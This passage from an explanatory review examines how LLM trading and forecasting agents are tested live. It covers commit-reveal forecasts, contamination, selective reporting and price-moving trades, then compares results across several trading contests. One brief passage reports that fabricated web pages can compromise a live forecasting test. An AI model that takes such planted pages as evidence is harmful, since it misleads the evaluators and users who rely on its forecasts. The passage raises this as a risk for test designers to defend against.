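4. At the deadline, the program stores Polymarket's current price for each question as a baseline.
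5. The agent reveals its probabilities and the salt. The program computes the hash again and accepts the forecast only if it matches the commitment.
6. After the reveal deadline, the program reads the outcomes from the system that Polymarket uses to settle its contracts. It calculates Brier scores for the agent and the stored prices, leaving out unresolved questions.

If the bank cuts rates, the agent can't claim it forecast 95%, because the hash wouldn't match. The salt keeps rivals from working out the forecast from its hash. Foresight Arena accepts only 10,001 probabilities per question, so without a salt, a computer could hash each one and see which matched.

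The procedure proves that a forecast existed by the deadline, but not that the outcome was still unknown then or that the named model, rather than a person, made the forecast. An agent can also commit to a forecast and never reveal it. If news during the reveal period shows that the forecast was bad, withholding it keeps the bad score off the agent's record. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe no penalty for this. Giving missing forecasts the worst possible score would remove the incentive to withhold them, though it would also penalize agents whose software crashed.

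Their paper contains only simulated results, and in August 2026 a survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), still described the live results as unavailable. A simpler method is to send forecasts to an organiser before a deadline, but then readers have to trust the organiser's records, and sometimes the entrants' too. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) used ForecastBench, which accepts at most three submissions per email, so the researchers ran their other agents offline and scored them on 229 questions once the answers were out. The researchers acknowledge that an agent running after the deadline could search for the answers, and readers have only their word for when the offline agents ran.

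### What a live agent can look up

A live agent with web access can find other people's forecasts. Paleka and colleagues cite the question of whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it at Manifold Markets, and explaining their reasons, since May 2023. A model that finds such a page can repeat the crowd's estimate. Organisers can block forecasting sites, but newspapers also quote market odds, and blocking more of the web deprives the model of legitimate evidence.

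Live search also exposes the model to false information. According to the August survey, the organisers of FutureX, a weekly live forecasting test, documented that fabricated web pages can compromise the test. Saving every page the model reads lets evaluators find the fabricated ones, but only after the model has made its forecast.

### Changes during the test

Developers learn from each round of a live test. Zhang and colleagues gave all their models the same prompt but revised it after observing failures, for example by changing how it presented the portfolio and past losses. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) tested systems that learn from the previous week's resolved FutureX questions before forecasting the next set. Learning from resolved questions is legitimate because the new outcomes are still unknown, and the researchers froze what the systems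 had learned before scoring them.

A higher score in the second round may come from the new prompt rather than a better model. A prompt that developers revised after watching one model fail may also suit that model better than its rivals. Organisers can publish the harness before each round and keep running the old version alongside the new one. Running both roughly doubles the cost, and an old harness may stop working when an exchange or data supplier changes its software.

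The model can change too, without the organisers doing anything. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeatedly tested how commercial models decide whether to invest in start-ups. Of four models tested in September 2025, the providers had retired two a year later, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth had kept its name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, but failed to give the promised notice in both cases that Facchini could check.

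Updating the model in the middle of a live test doesn't leak outcomes, because each decision still comes before its outcome, but the final score then combines the results of two models. An update is riskier in a replay of past data, because the new version may have been trained on information about the test period.

Facchini recommends that every response carry a record of the model version that produced it, which providers would have to supply honestly. Evaluators can also ask the same questions every day and look for changes in the answers, although they will miss model changes that don't affect those answers. Running an open-weight model on their own computers lets evaluators control the version, but excludes the strongest commercial models.

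### Runs that nobody publishes

People can't change a recorded decision, but they can choose which records to show. An organiser might run ten contests and publish only the most exciting one, or an entrant might use several accounts and advertise only the one that did best. When there are many entries, the best can look good by luck alone.

Secret entrants add to this risk. Prediction Arena tested an unreleased version of xAI's Grok under the name "mystery-model-alpha". Zhang and colleagues later disclosed its identity and reported its losses. With a less open organiser, a developer could claim such a model only if it won.

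Organisers can limit selective reporting by announcing the entrants, dates and scoring rule in advance, then publishing every run, including crashes and withdrawals. They could still hide runs they never announced. A blockchain has the same limitation, because it keeps every forecast an account reveals but doesn't show which other accounts belong to the same person.

### Trades that move the price

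In a thin market, where few people are trading, an agent's own orders can change the price. Suppose a prediction market has 100 contracts for sale at $0.40 and another 100 at $0.50. An agent that buys all 200 pays $90. The last trade was at $0.50, so an evaluator who uses that price values the contracts at $100, a profit of 11% without any news. If the best offer from a buyer is $0.38, selling all 200 at that price would bring only $76.

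Zhang and colleagues value contracts at the price buyers currently offer, which avoids recording false profits. They also say their agents' trades were too small to move prices much. That may be true in busy markets, but it is less plausible in markets where their orders failed because nobody was there to trade.

Wang limits each order to 1% of a stock's average daily trading volume and charges for its estimated effect on the price. The charge is the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of daily volume. For a stock with a daily volatility of 2%, an order at the limit costs

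2% × √0.01 = 0.2%.

Wang uses these rules in a backtest, but a live test could use the same limit. That limit wouldn't help when there is almost no trading, and it wouldn't show whether a strategy would work with more money.

Even with sealed forecasts, someone in Foresight Arena could place orders just before the deadline to push the stored baseline price away from a sensible value, making it easier to beat. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov make this more expensive by choosing busy markets. Averaging the price over several hours would make it more expensive still, but the baseline would then be slightly out of date.

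### Each day happens only once

The guarantee applies to a particular model at a particular time. Once the day is over, its prices and news become historical data that developers can train on. The test's records may also end up in training data. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes a live test whose logs form a growing dataset of decisions and outcomes. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hindcast* that a question about the future for last year's models falls within this year's training data.

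A model's score on live questions from March 2026 stays uncontaminated even if its forecasts later appear in a training set. But those questions are no longer a clean test for a model released in September. Contamination resistance depends on when a model is tested, so a dataset of old live questions doesn't keep it.

Running tests live makes it hard to compare models released at different times. Suppose model A traded live in March and model B comes out in September. If B trades live in the autumn, it faces a different market from A. Replaying March gives B the same market, but B may remember what happened. Researchers can at least keep later pages out of a replay's search results. Ye and colleagues give models a fixed collection of old Reddit posts, and *FutureSim* (2026) uses stored news articles for 330 questions that resolved between January and March 2026. Neither collection can remove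 what a newer model learned in training, so Ye and colleagues plan to add newer markets as models improve.

The fairest comparison is to run A again in the autumn, on the same days as B. This requires A to still be available, and two of Facchini's four models were unavailable within a year. Organisers who want a lasting point of comparison could run the same open-weight model in every round. Its results would show whether a period was easy or hard for that model, although the same market might have been easier or harder for a different one.

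## How have AI models done when trading live?

Most AI models have lost money trading live. The AI blog Flat Circle tracked 11 contests in which AI models trade live markets. According to a Bloomberg report that ThinkAdvisor (2026) carried in May, at least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two. Models that made money did not necessarily beat the market.

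Results have depended a lot on what the models traded. When share prices were rising, models that bought ordinary shares without borrowing mostly made small gains, often smaller than an index fund's. Models that traded with borrowed money or on prediction markets mostly lost money, sometimes more than half of what they started with. The contests below ran between spring 2025 and spring 2026, so even their newest models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are older than the best available now.

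### Trading with borrowed money

Alpha Arena's first season ran from October 18 to November 3, 2025. Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. The models traded perpetual futures on six coins, including Bitcoin and Dogecoin. A perpetual future is a contract that follows a coin's price and never expires. Traders can bet that the price will rise (going long) or fall (going short), and can also use leverage to take a position larger than the money they put up. With 20 times leverage, a 1% price move changes the trader's stake by 20%, and a 5% move in the wrong direction wipes it out.

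Every two or three minutes, the harness sent each model recent prices, trading volumes and technical indicators, which traders calculate from past prices. The models got no news, couldn't search the web and had no record of their past decisions beyond their open positions. Each model returned an order, its size and leverage, and a plan for when to take profits or cut losses. In trial runs, the models had traded so often that fees wiped out their gains. Nof1 then encouraged fewer, larger positions and introduced leverage, which reduced the overtrading but made each mistake more expensive.

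One trade by Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how much difference leverage makes. On October 19, its account was worth about $10,300, and it used leverage to buy about $67,000 worth of Bitcoin. Bitcoin rose 2.6% in less than 16 hours, which earned Claude about $1,750, or 17% of its account. By the next morning, Claude was up 23% since the start of the contest, but it finished the season down 42%.

ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances. Qwen3 Max won with $12,231 and DeepSeek V3.1 came second with $10,489. Claude had $5,799 left, Gemini 2.5 Pro had $5,445, Grok 4 had $4,208 and GPT-5 had $4,126. Together, the six models turned $60,000 into about $42,300, a loss of 29.5%. These balances came from Nof1's founder, and the contest's website showed lower ones. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss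 at 63%, compared with 59% by the founder's figures.

Bitcoin traded at about $107,000 at both the start and the end of the contest, so someone who held it throughout would have roughly broken even and finished third. Gemini, Grok and GPT-5, which had gone short most often in Nof1's early runs, took the last three places.

Season 1.5 moved to US technology shares in November 2025. Eight models each received $10,000 for each of four two-week contests, making 32 accounts and $320,000 in all. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a science-fair paper about the season, describes a baseline contest with a new prompt and wider data, including news and company fundamentals. In the other three, the models had to trade defensively, could see how their rivals were doing, or used high leverage.

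The extra information didn't prevent heavy losses. ThinkAdvisor reports that the 32 accounts together lost about a third of their money, and only six finished in profit. US technology shares fell by far less than that in those two weeks, so most of the loss must have come from the models' own trading. Grok 4.20 got the best result, in the contest where it could see its rivals' performance. It made 158 trades there, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt.

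Finviz's *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading*, which relies on a post on X, reports that Grok 4.20 gained 10% to 12% in total and was the only model to end the season in profit. This is compatible with six profitable accounts, because a model could make money in one contest and lose more in the others. If the report is right, Qwen, which won the previous season, lost money overall in this one. Gemini 3 Pro led after the first day, according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025), but did not keep its lead.

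In May 2026, Nof1 was still preparing season two, in which models would be able to search the web, think for longer and take several steps before trading. Its founder Jay Azhang told Bloomberg that LLMs "can't really make money by themselves" and need a sophisticated harness and data platform to have a chance. He may well be right, but he has an interest in saying so, because Nof1's business is a system for building AI trading agents.

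*Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), from the University of Hong Kong's business school, reports a test with leverage in a calmer market. Ten models traded currencies live for six weeks, starting in April 2026. Each had $100,000 and the same data, tools and leverage settings, and could trade major currency pairs, the S&P index and precious metals. Qwen3.5 Plus gained 9.9%, and Kimi K2.5 and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite also made money. GLM and GPT-5.4 roughly broke even, while DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.1%, the most of any model.

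The obvious benchmark for most of these trades is a return of zero, because when the euro rises against the dollar, the dollar falls against the euro, and a passive investor can't profit from a general rise in currencies. By that standard, the ten models did better as a group than those in Alpha Arena, though several had substantial losses. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek used relatively high leverage and had larger drawdowns (falls from an account's previous peak), while GPT-5.4 kept its positions small and its account value changed little. HKU Business School's release isn't entirely consistent about which model won, since it names Qwen as the most profitable but elsewhere credits Kimi with the strongest six-week return.

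### Shares without borrowed money

*Time Travel is Cheating* introduced DeepFund, a live test that ran through the crash in US shares after the tariff announcements of spring 2025. Only Grok 3 made money, gaining 1.1%, although about half of the models beat the S&P 500. One model invested about 90% of its cash immediately and had the largest fall, 14.5%. A more cautious one kept about 60% in cash, so it had money to buy shares when prices were low.

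Caution was less useful in LiveTradeBench because prices mostly rose. Yu and colleagues ran 21 models for 50 trading days, from August 18 to October 24, 2025. The models divided a simulated portfolio between cash and shares in 15 large US companies, using live prices, recent news and a short memory of previous days. They couldn't borrow or go short, and the formula for the portfolio's value leaves out trading costs.

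All 21 models made money in shares. Their returns ranged from 1.8% for a Qwen3 reasoning model to 6.3% for GPT-4.1, with an average of 3.6%. The S&P 500 rose by about 5% between the same dates, and only four models gained more than 5%, so most earned less than an index fund would have.

The worst day for shares was October 10, when Tesla fell more than 5% and Amazon and Nvidia more than 4%. Every model lost money that day, but Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the least because it had moved more of its portfolio into cash. But over the whole test it gained only 2.0%, the second-lowest return in shares, probably in part because its cash earned nothing while prices rose.

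*AI-Trader* ran six models in US and Chinese shares from October 1 to November 7, 2025, and in cryptocurrencies from November 1 to 14. The models were given only their holdings and current prices, but they had tools to look up price data, search the web, read financial news, do calculations and trade. In the US, they could trade hourly in any company in the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology firms. In the other two markets they traded daily, in 50 large Shanghai companies and ten coins. The paper mentions no trading fees. The table compares the models' returns with those of an index for each market.

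| Model | US shares | Chinese shares | Crypto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M2 | 9.6% | 1.3% | −14.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.4% | −1.2% | −12.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 0.8% | −15.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | −3.5% | −16.4% |
| Qwen3 Max | 0.4% | −3.9% | −16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.1% | −1.5% | −18.6% |
| Holding the index | 1.9% | 1.7% | −14.3% |

MiniMax-M2 and DeepSeek beat the US index by a wide margin but took more risk. The volatility of their returns was 25% to 26%, compared with 17% for the index fund. In China, no model beat the index.

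In crypto, only DeepSeek did better than the index, losing 12.2% while the index lost 14.3%. Someone who kept 15% of their money in cash and the rest in the index would have lost the same amount (0.85 × 14.3% = 12.2%), so DeepSeek's result didn't require choosing better coins. Its cash holdings peaked at 41%.

DeepSeek V3.1 traded on October 10 in both AI-Trader and LiveTradeBench, with different results. In AI-Trader, it found a post by Donald Trump threatening "massive tariffs" on Chinese goods, cut technology shares from about 99% of its portfolio to 70%, and avoided much of the fall. In LiveTradeBench, it was one of the worst performers that day. The tests' setups may explain the difference, since AI-Trader let the model search for news itself and trade every hour, while LiveTradeBench had it set its portfolio once a day.

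Rankings didn't carry over from one contest to another, even when the contests overlapped. Qwen3 Max won Alpha Arena in October, but in AI-Trader it came fifth of six in US shares and in crypto, and last in Chinese shares. GPT-5 came last in Alpha Arena but had one of the best returns on shares in LiveTradeBench.

### Real money on prediction markets

Yu and colleagues also had their 21 models trade ten contracts on Polymarket, on questions such as whether the US would enter a recession in 2025. Only four models made money. Returns ranged from −57.6% for the Qwen3 reasoning model to +20.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the average was −22.1%. GPT-4.1, which did best at trading shares, lost 33.7%.

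Those trades were simulated. In Prediction Arena, Zhang and colleagues gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi, another prediction market, for 57 days from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices, its own positions and a summary of its recent wins and losses. It could then search the web, write notes for later and place trades. The harness prevented each model from putting more than 15% of its account into one market.

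The researchers picked 29 series of contracts for all the models to choose from, covering subjects such as share indexes, inflation, temperatures, politics, film awards and sports. From February 9, the same models also traded real money on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange for contracts.

| Model | Kalshi, to Feb 14 | Kalshi, 57 days | Kalshi trades | Polymarket, Feb 9–Mar 9 | Polymarket trades |
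| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −16.0% | 361 | −0.1% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20 | −4.4% | −20.0% | 424 | −1.9% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −20.5% | 452 | −0.4% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −25.9% | 886 | −2.7% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −30.5% | 664 | −1.8% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −30.8% | 129 | 0.0% | 0 |

All six models lost money on Kalshi, 24.0% on average. Prediction markets have no equivalent of an index fund, because one side of each contract loses what the other gains, so the natural comparison is holding cash, which would have beaten every model. Buying contracts at random would also have returned about zero on average before costs, if prices were about right.

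Although the contest covered a range of subjects, between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were weather contracts, such as those on a city's highest temperature that day, because these contracts are frequent and settle quickly. Grok 4.20 made a profit on 53.3% of its settled weather positions and Grok 4.1 Fast on 15.8%. These win rates don't determine the models' returns, which also depend on the prices they paid.

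Before the main test, Grok 4.20 made 10.9% in 23 days, the only profitable run with real money on Kalshi that the researchers recorded. In the main test, it was up 15.5% by February 6. On February 11, several related positions settled against it at about the same time, and its account fell 9.0% in under six hours. It still led on February 14 but ended the test down 20.0%, behind GLM-4.7.

### Why the losses on Polymarket were smaller

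On Polymarket, the average loss was 1.1%. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same four weeks, but their other figures suggest that the Kalshi loss in those weeks was smaller, though still far more than 1.1%. The average Kalshi account had fallen from $10,000 to about $8,620 by February 14 and was at about $7,600 by March 9, a loss of about 12% over the last 23 days. For the 22.6% figure to be right, the average account would have to have fallen from about $9,800 on February 9 to about $8,620 five days later, which seems unlikely.

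The simplest explanation for the smaller losses on Polymarket is that the models bet less there. Together they made about 17 trades a day on Polymarket and 51 on Kalshi. Grok 4.1 Fast got the best Polymarket result by not trading. The amount bet would matter more than the number of trades, but Zhang and colleagues don't report it for the two platforms. A model that kept 95% of its account in cash and lost 22% of the rest would lose only 1.1% overall, even if it chose contracts no better than a model that invested everything.

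The contracts also differed. On Kalshi, the models had to choose from a fixed list, and many of the contracts on it settled within a day. A model that was bad at predicting temperatures could lose its whole stake in the evening and bet again the next morning. On Polymarket, the models could look for subjects they understood better and buy contracts on events months away. The price of such a contract may hardly move in four weeks, so a bad forecast might not have cost the model any money yet.

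Trading costs may also have contributed. In prediction markets, the gap between the buying and selling prices is often 2 to 5 cents. On Kalshi, a trader sells a position by buying the opposite side. Suppose a model buys "yes" at 50 cents, then exits by buying "no" at 52 cents. The two contracts together pay $1, so the model has spent $1.02 to get $1 back and lost 4% of its stake. If each stake were 10% of its account, 25 such reversals would cost it about 10% of the account, even if market prices never moved. The models would have paid this cost often, because they closed between 51% and 83% of their positions before settlement.

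Reversing a position on Polymarket costs money in the same way, but the search tools there filtered out markets with little trading, where the gap between buying and selling prices tends to be widest. The Polymarket harness also let the models record general beliefs about markets and plan for later rounds, so a difference in results could come from the software rather than the exchange.

Polymarket's prices may also have been easier to beat. LiveTradeBench is evidence against this, since its models lost an average of 22.1% trading at Polymarket prices. Those were different models trading at a different time, but they could also only use the ten contracts they were given. This suggests that the freedom to choose contracts, or not to bet, mattered more than the exchange. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their models chose better markets or found more favourable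 prices. Testing this would require offering the same contracts and tools on both exchanges at the same time, and recording how much money each model put at risk.

### A 6% gain in three days

Zhang and colleagues added four newer models on March 6 and reported their results three days later. On Polymarket, Gemini 3.1 Pro had gained 6.02%, the highest return of any model in the paper's main results there. Gemini made no trades on Kalshi, and the paper takes this difference as a sign that searching for markets suits it better than choosing from a fixed list.

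Three days is far too short to support that conclusion. Models can put up to 15% of their account into one market, so a single bet can produce the entire gain. A model that puts 6% of its account into contracts at 50 cents will either double that stake or lose it, so its account rises or falls by 6%. Gemini made 76 trades, but a few large ones could still have decided the result.

These models also traded with simulated money, so nobody had to take the other side of their orders. Some of Gemini's 76 trades might not have gone through on the real exchange, and those trades could have either made or lost money.

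Gemini was also the best of four models. Over the same three days, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.06% on Polymarket, more than Gemini gained. The other two, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4, made only five trades between them. Zhang and colleagues warn that market movements alone can produce differences of 5% in three days, and they describe the results as preliminary.

It would be unreasonable to extrapolate from the 6.02% gain, because a trader who made that much every three days would multiply their money more than 1,200 times in a year. Grok 4.20 had been ahead by much more, and for much longer, before it lost 31% from its peak.

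### The contests side by side

Public contests may make AI trading look worse than it is. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told Bloomberg that the same agents should do better inside a good hedge fund, with private research and better trade execution. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has seen no AI trading bot with a lasting edge, but he expects anyone who builds one to keep quiet about it, which would keep the most successful systems out of public rankings.

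The table lists the results in order of starting date. A dash means there is no obvious market return to compare with, or no reliable figure for one. The table leaves out Agent Market Arena, the live test in *When Agents Trade*, because it compares trading agents as well as models.

| Test | Dates | Market | In profit | Returns | Holding the market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepFund | Spring 2025 | US shares | 1 model | Best: +1.1% | Beat about half the models |
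| LiveTradeBench | Aug 18–Oct 24, 2025 | US shares | 21 of 21 | +1.8% to +6.3% | About +5% |
| LiveTradeBench | Aug 18–Oct 24, 2025 | Polymarket | 4 of 21 | −57.6% to +20.5% | – |
| AI-Trader | Oct 1–Nov 7, 2025 | US shares | 5 of 6 | −0.1% to +9.6% | +1.9% |
| AI-Trader | Oct 1–Nov 7, 2025 | Chinese shares | 2 of 6 | −3.9% to +1.3% | +1.7% |
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | Oct 18–Nov 3, 2025 | Crypto, with leverage | 2 of 6 | −58.7% to +22.3% | About 0% (Bitcoin) |
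| AI-Trader | Nov 1–14, 2025 | Crypto | 0 of 6 | −18.6% to −12.2% | −14.3% |
| Alpha Arena, season 1.5 | Two weeks from Nov 2025 | US technology shares | 6 of 32 accounts | About −33% overall | – |
| Prediction Arena | Jan 12–Mar 9, 2026 | Kalshi | 0 of 6 | −30.8% to −16.0% | – |
| Prediction Arena | Feb 9–Mar 9, 2026 | Polymarket | 0 of 6 | −2.7% to 0.0% | – |
| Prediction Arena, newer models | Mar 6–9, 2026 | Kalshi, simulated money | 1 of 4 | −4.1% to +1.2% | – |
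| Prediction Arena, newer models | Mar 6–9, 2026 | Polymarket, simulated money | 2 of 4 | −10.1% to +6.0% | – |
| University of Hong Kong | Six weeks from Apr 2026 | Mainly currencies, with leverage | At least 3 of 10 | −15.1% to +9.9% | – |

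## Does profit show good reasoning?

An AI agent that gains 8% in a year may have found companies that other investors undervalued. Another agent may gain the same 8% by keeping a third of its money in cash and spreading the rest across a stock market that rises 12%. The second agent has shown no judgment about companies, but a contest that ranks models by return would rank them equally.

An agent's return depends not only on its forecasting skill but also on how much of its money it invests, which styles of share it favours, how large its bets are, what it pays in fees, and what information and actions its harness allows. Some of these factors depend on the model and others on the test's design, but most contests publish only the overall return.

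### Taking a return apart

Wang designed a backtest to separate the parts. Six models traded 56 large US companies in three periods: the rising market of 2026 (up to November 11), the slow decline of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. Each agent started with $100,000 and made decisions after every fifth market close. It could hold up to ten stocks but couldn't borrow or go short. The harness gave it the state of the market, its own portfolio, and each stock's recent returns, technical indicators and up to three headlines. Orders went through at the next opening, with trading costs, and spare cash earned interest.

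Most of the models traded each period both with real company names and without them. In the runs without names, companies appeared under codes such as S01, dates became day numbers, and every price series started at 100. Some models also repeated a period several times, which brought the total to 91 runs.

For each run, Wang fitted a regression to the portfolio's daily returns:

*r* = α + *b*₁ × market + *b*₂ × size + *b*₃ × growth + *b*₄ × momentum + error

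Here *r* is the portfolio's return above the risk-free rate, and the market factor is the return above that rate of a fund tracking the S&P 500. The size factor is the return of small companies minus that fund's return, and the growth factor is the return of the Nasdaq-100 minus the fund's. The momentum factor is the return of the top third of the 56 stocks, ranked by recent performance, minus the return of the bottom third. The *b* values measure the portfolio's exposure to each factor, and α is the alpha, the return that remains after accounting for those exposures.

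The table shows the average results for 2026 in the runs without names.

| Model | Runs | Return | Market beta | Alpha, per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 8.1% | 0.59 | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 7.8% | 0.35 | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 7.2% | 0.59 | −1.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 | 6.3% | 0.70 | −1.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 2.4% | 0.23 | −3.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | −0.6% | 0.19 | −8.7% |
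| S&P 500 fund | – | 12.1% | 1.00 | 0% |

None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha in any period. This alone is weak evidence, because a single run's alpha typically had a standard error of 7.2 percentage points a year, so an agent would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year to reach significance. The average alpha over all the runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so even a modest average alpha of 1% a year looks unlikely.

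In the median run, exposures accounted for 78% of the return. Wang calculates this share by adding up the sizes of the gains and losses, ignoring their signs, so it isn't a share of the profit. Suppose a portfolio gains 6 points from the market and 1 from momentum, and loses 1 through its growth exposure and 2 through its alpha. Its profit is 4 points, but the sizes add up to 10. Exposures make up 8 of those 10 points, or 80%.

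On an average day in 2026, the agents had 57% of their money in stocks. A portfolio with 57% in the S&P 500 fund and the rest in cash would have earned about 6.9% plus interest, while the runs without names averaged about 5.5%. In 2022, the same agents lost less because they held less of their money in stocks.

Real names also affected how much the agents invested. In 43 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the model saw names, the runs with names returned 1.3 points more on average. They also had a beta 0.21 higher on average, and significant alphas were no more common among them. Their higher returns on a leaderboard would therefore not show that the models were using what they knew about the companies.

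A simple trend-following rule, which uses moving averages of past prices and makes no forecast, gained 19.0% in 2026, more than any agent did. This is a reason not to treat a high return as a sign of intelligence, but the rule was the best of five such rules that Wang tried. The other four returned between −6.5% and 4.9%, and four of the six models had higher average returns than any of them.

### Comparing trades with random ones

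Wang scored each of the 9,101 buys and sells in the 91 runs. The score for a buy was the stock's return minus the S&P 500 fund's over the next five trading days, and the score for a sale was the reverse. The average score was −0.10%, with a 95% interval from −0.30% to 0.09%, and half of the trades had a positive score.

The index is a flawed benchmark here because the list of stocks has survivorship bias. Twenty trading days after a trade, the stocks the agents had bought were 1.01% ahead of the fund, and the stocks they had sold were 0.94% ahead, so the lead over the fund is weak evidence of skill.

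Wang therefore also compared the trades with random choices from the same list. Suppose an agent buys Nvidia on a Monday. The test replaces Nvidia with another stock chosen at random from the same sector, keeping the day and direction of the trade, and does the same for every other trade in the run. Repeating this 1,000 times produces 1,000 imaginary runs. If the agent's average trade beat the average trade in 600 of them, the agent is at the 60th percentile. An agent with no skill at choosing stocks should be at the 50th on average.

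The agents' 91 runs averaged the 54th percentile. If the runs were independent, an average of 91 random percentiles would typically differ from 50 by about 3 points, so 54 is well within the range of chance. The actual margin is wider because many runs involved the same model in the same market. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th. Chance alone would put four or five in each group.

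Wang repeated the exercise with whole portfolios, swapping the stocks but keeping the size of each holding. On average, the agents' portfolios ranked at the 48th percentile when replacements came from the same sector and at the 55th when they could come from any sector, so the agents may have gained a little from choosing sectors. The swaps can't detect skill at choosing when to invest, because the swapped portfolios trade on the same days as the real ones. But the agents showed little sign of that skill either, since they sold most of their stocks near the bottom of the 2020 crash.

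### Trading without the news

LLMs are best at reading, so one might expect them to make money from the news. The five models that traded regularly tended to buy stocks with positive headlines, and they paid more attention to the kinds of news that usually move prices. Good news about a company's earnings or guidance (its own forecasts) made them 1.5 to 2.8 times as likely to buy the stock as other good news did.

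To test whether the headlines improved returns, Wang had GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade all three periods without them. Over 18 pairs of runs, removing the headlines changed the return by −0.3 points on average, with a 95% interval from −3.4 to 2.7. Giving each stock another company's headlines changed it by −2.2 points (−5.3 to 1.1). Neither loss is distinguishable from zero, but the intervals don't rule out that the headlines helped by a few points.

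The agents gave news as the reason for 29% of their trades, but prices had usually moved before they could trade, as with Wang's simple headline rule. The news score in their prompts had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with stocks' returns relative to the S&P 500 fund over the next five days.

Careful reading may therefore earn nothing, and fees can remove any small gain. When GPT-5.6 Luna rated the tone of headlines, its ratings had a small but statistically significant correlation of 0.021 with the next day's returns. A strategy that held the best-rated stocks would have replaced 82% of them every day. A trading cost of 0.027% on each purchase and sale would have wiped out the gain, so an account balance wouldn't have shown that the ratings contained some real information.

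The six models were small or mid-size, and they made each decision from a single prompt, without search tools or a long memory. Wang's results show how a test can separate exposure from skill, but they don't rule out skill in a leading model with better tools.

### A stronger model with web search

In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) report the best evidence that such a model can pick stocks. Every night after the market closed, from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked a leading American model, which they don't name, to rate every company in the Russell 1000 index of large US companies from −5 to +5. The model searched the web itself. Chen and Pu then calculated the return from buying the 20 top-rated stocks at the next opening and replacing them a day later, with more money in the larger companies.

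This portfolio gained about 50%, while the index gained 26%. After adjusting for the market and five other factors, Chen and Pu found an alpha of 0.184% a day, or about 46% a year, with a *t*-statistic of 2.46. (The *t*-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 count as significant.) They estimate that trading costs would reduce the alpha by less than a tenth.

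That would be an extraordinary result if it lasted. The *t*-statistic implies a 95% interval from roughly 9% to 83% a year, so the true alpha could be far smaller than the reported figure. Chen and Pu also tried larger portfolios, and the alpha shrank quickly. If they settled on 20 stocks after seeing those results, the *t*-statistic overstates the evidence. Weighting by size could also make the result depend on a few companies. The largest company in their data was worth about $5 trillion and the median about $15 billion. A portfolio of the largest company and 19 of median size would have about 95% of its money in the largest.

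Across all the stocks, the correlation between the model's ratings and the next day's returns was 0.00. This is compatible with the alpha, because the 20 top-rated stocks are only 2% of the index, and an advantage of 0.18% is small compared with daily price movements of around 3%. The lowest-rated stocks did about as well as the market. Chen and Pu suggest this is because good news is usually clear, while companies obscure bad news, but they didn't test this explanation.

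The contrast with Wang's results has several possible causes. Chen and Pu used a stronger model, which could search for information and choose from about 1,000 companies. They also tested it only during a single nine-month rally. Running small and large models through the same harness on the same days would show how much the model contributes.

### How much comes from the harness?

Agent Market Arena, the live test in *When Agents Trade*, was close to this. It combined five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, with four agent designs. InvestorAgent is a single agent with a memory, TradeAgent is a team of analysts and traders, HedgeFundAgent has agents that imitate famous investors and report to a manager, and DeepFundAgent learns from its past portfolios. In August and September 2025, each of the 20 combinations decided every day whether to buy, sell or hold shares in Tesla and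 the drug company BioMarin, as well as Bitcoin and Ether.

*When Agents Trade* concludes that the agent's design matters more than the model. With GPT-4.1, for example, the return on Tesla was 40.8% in InvestorAgent and −38.7% in TradeAgent. Holding Tesla would have gained 46.9%, more than any combination of design and model did.

However, the conclusion depends heavily on HedgeFundAgent, which had exactly the same results with all five models. Its return on Tesla was −29.15% every time, and its returns on the other three assets also matched to two decimal places. The paper attributes the smaller differences between models to the design's hierarchy, which combines the views of sixteen sub-agents. But five models seem unlikely to produce such closely matching results for two months unless the design made their answers almost irrelevant or the software had a fault.

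Without HedgeFundAgent, the comparison on Tesla is much closer. On average, the gap between the best and worst models within one design was 40 points, and the gap between the best and worst designs with one model was 42. This slightly overstates the effect of the models, since the extremes of five results tend to be further apart than those of three. Model and design both mattered, and they interacted. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the best model in TradeAgent and the worst in InvestorAgent. Two months of trading in four assets is too little to show which matters more.

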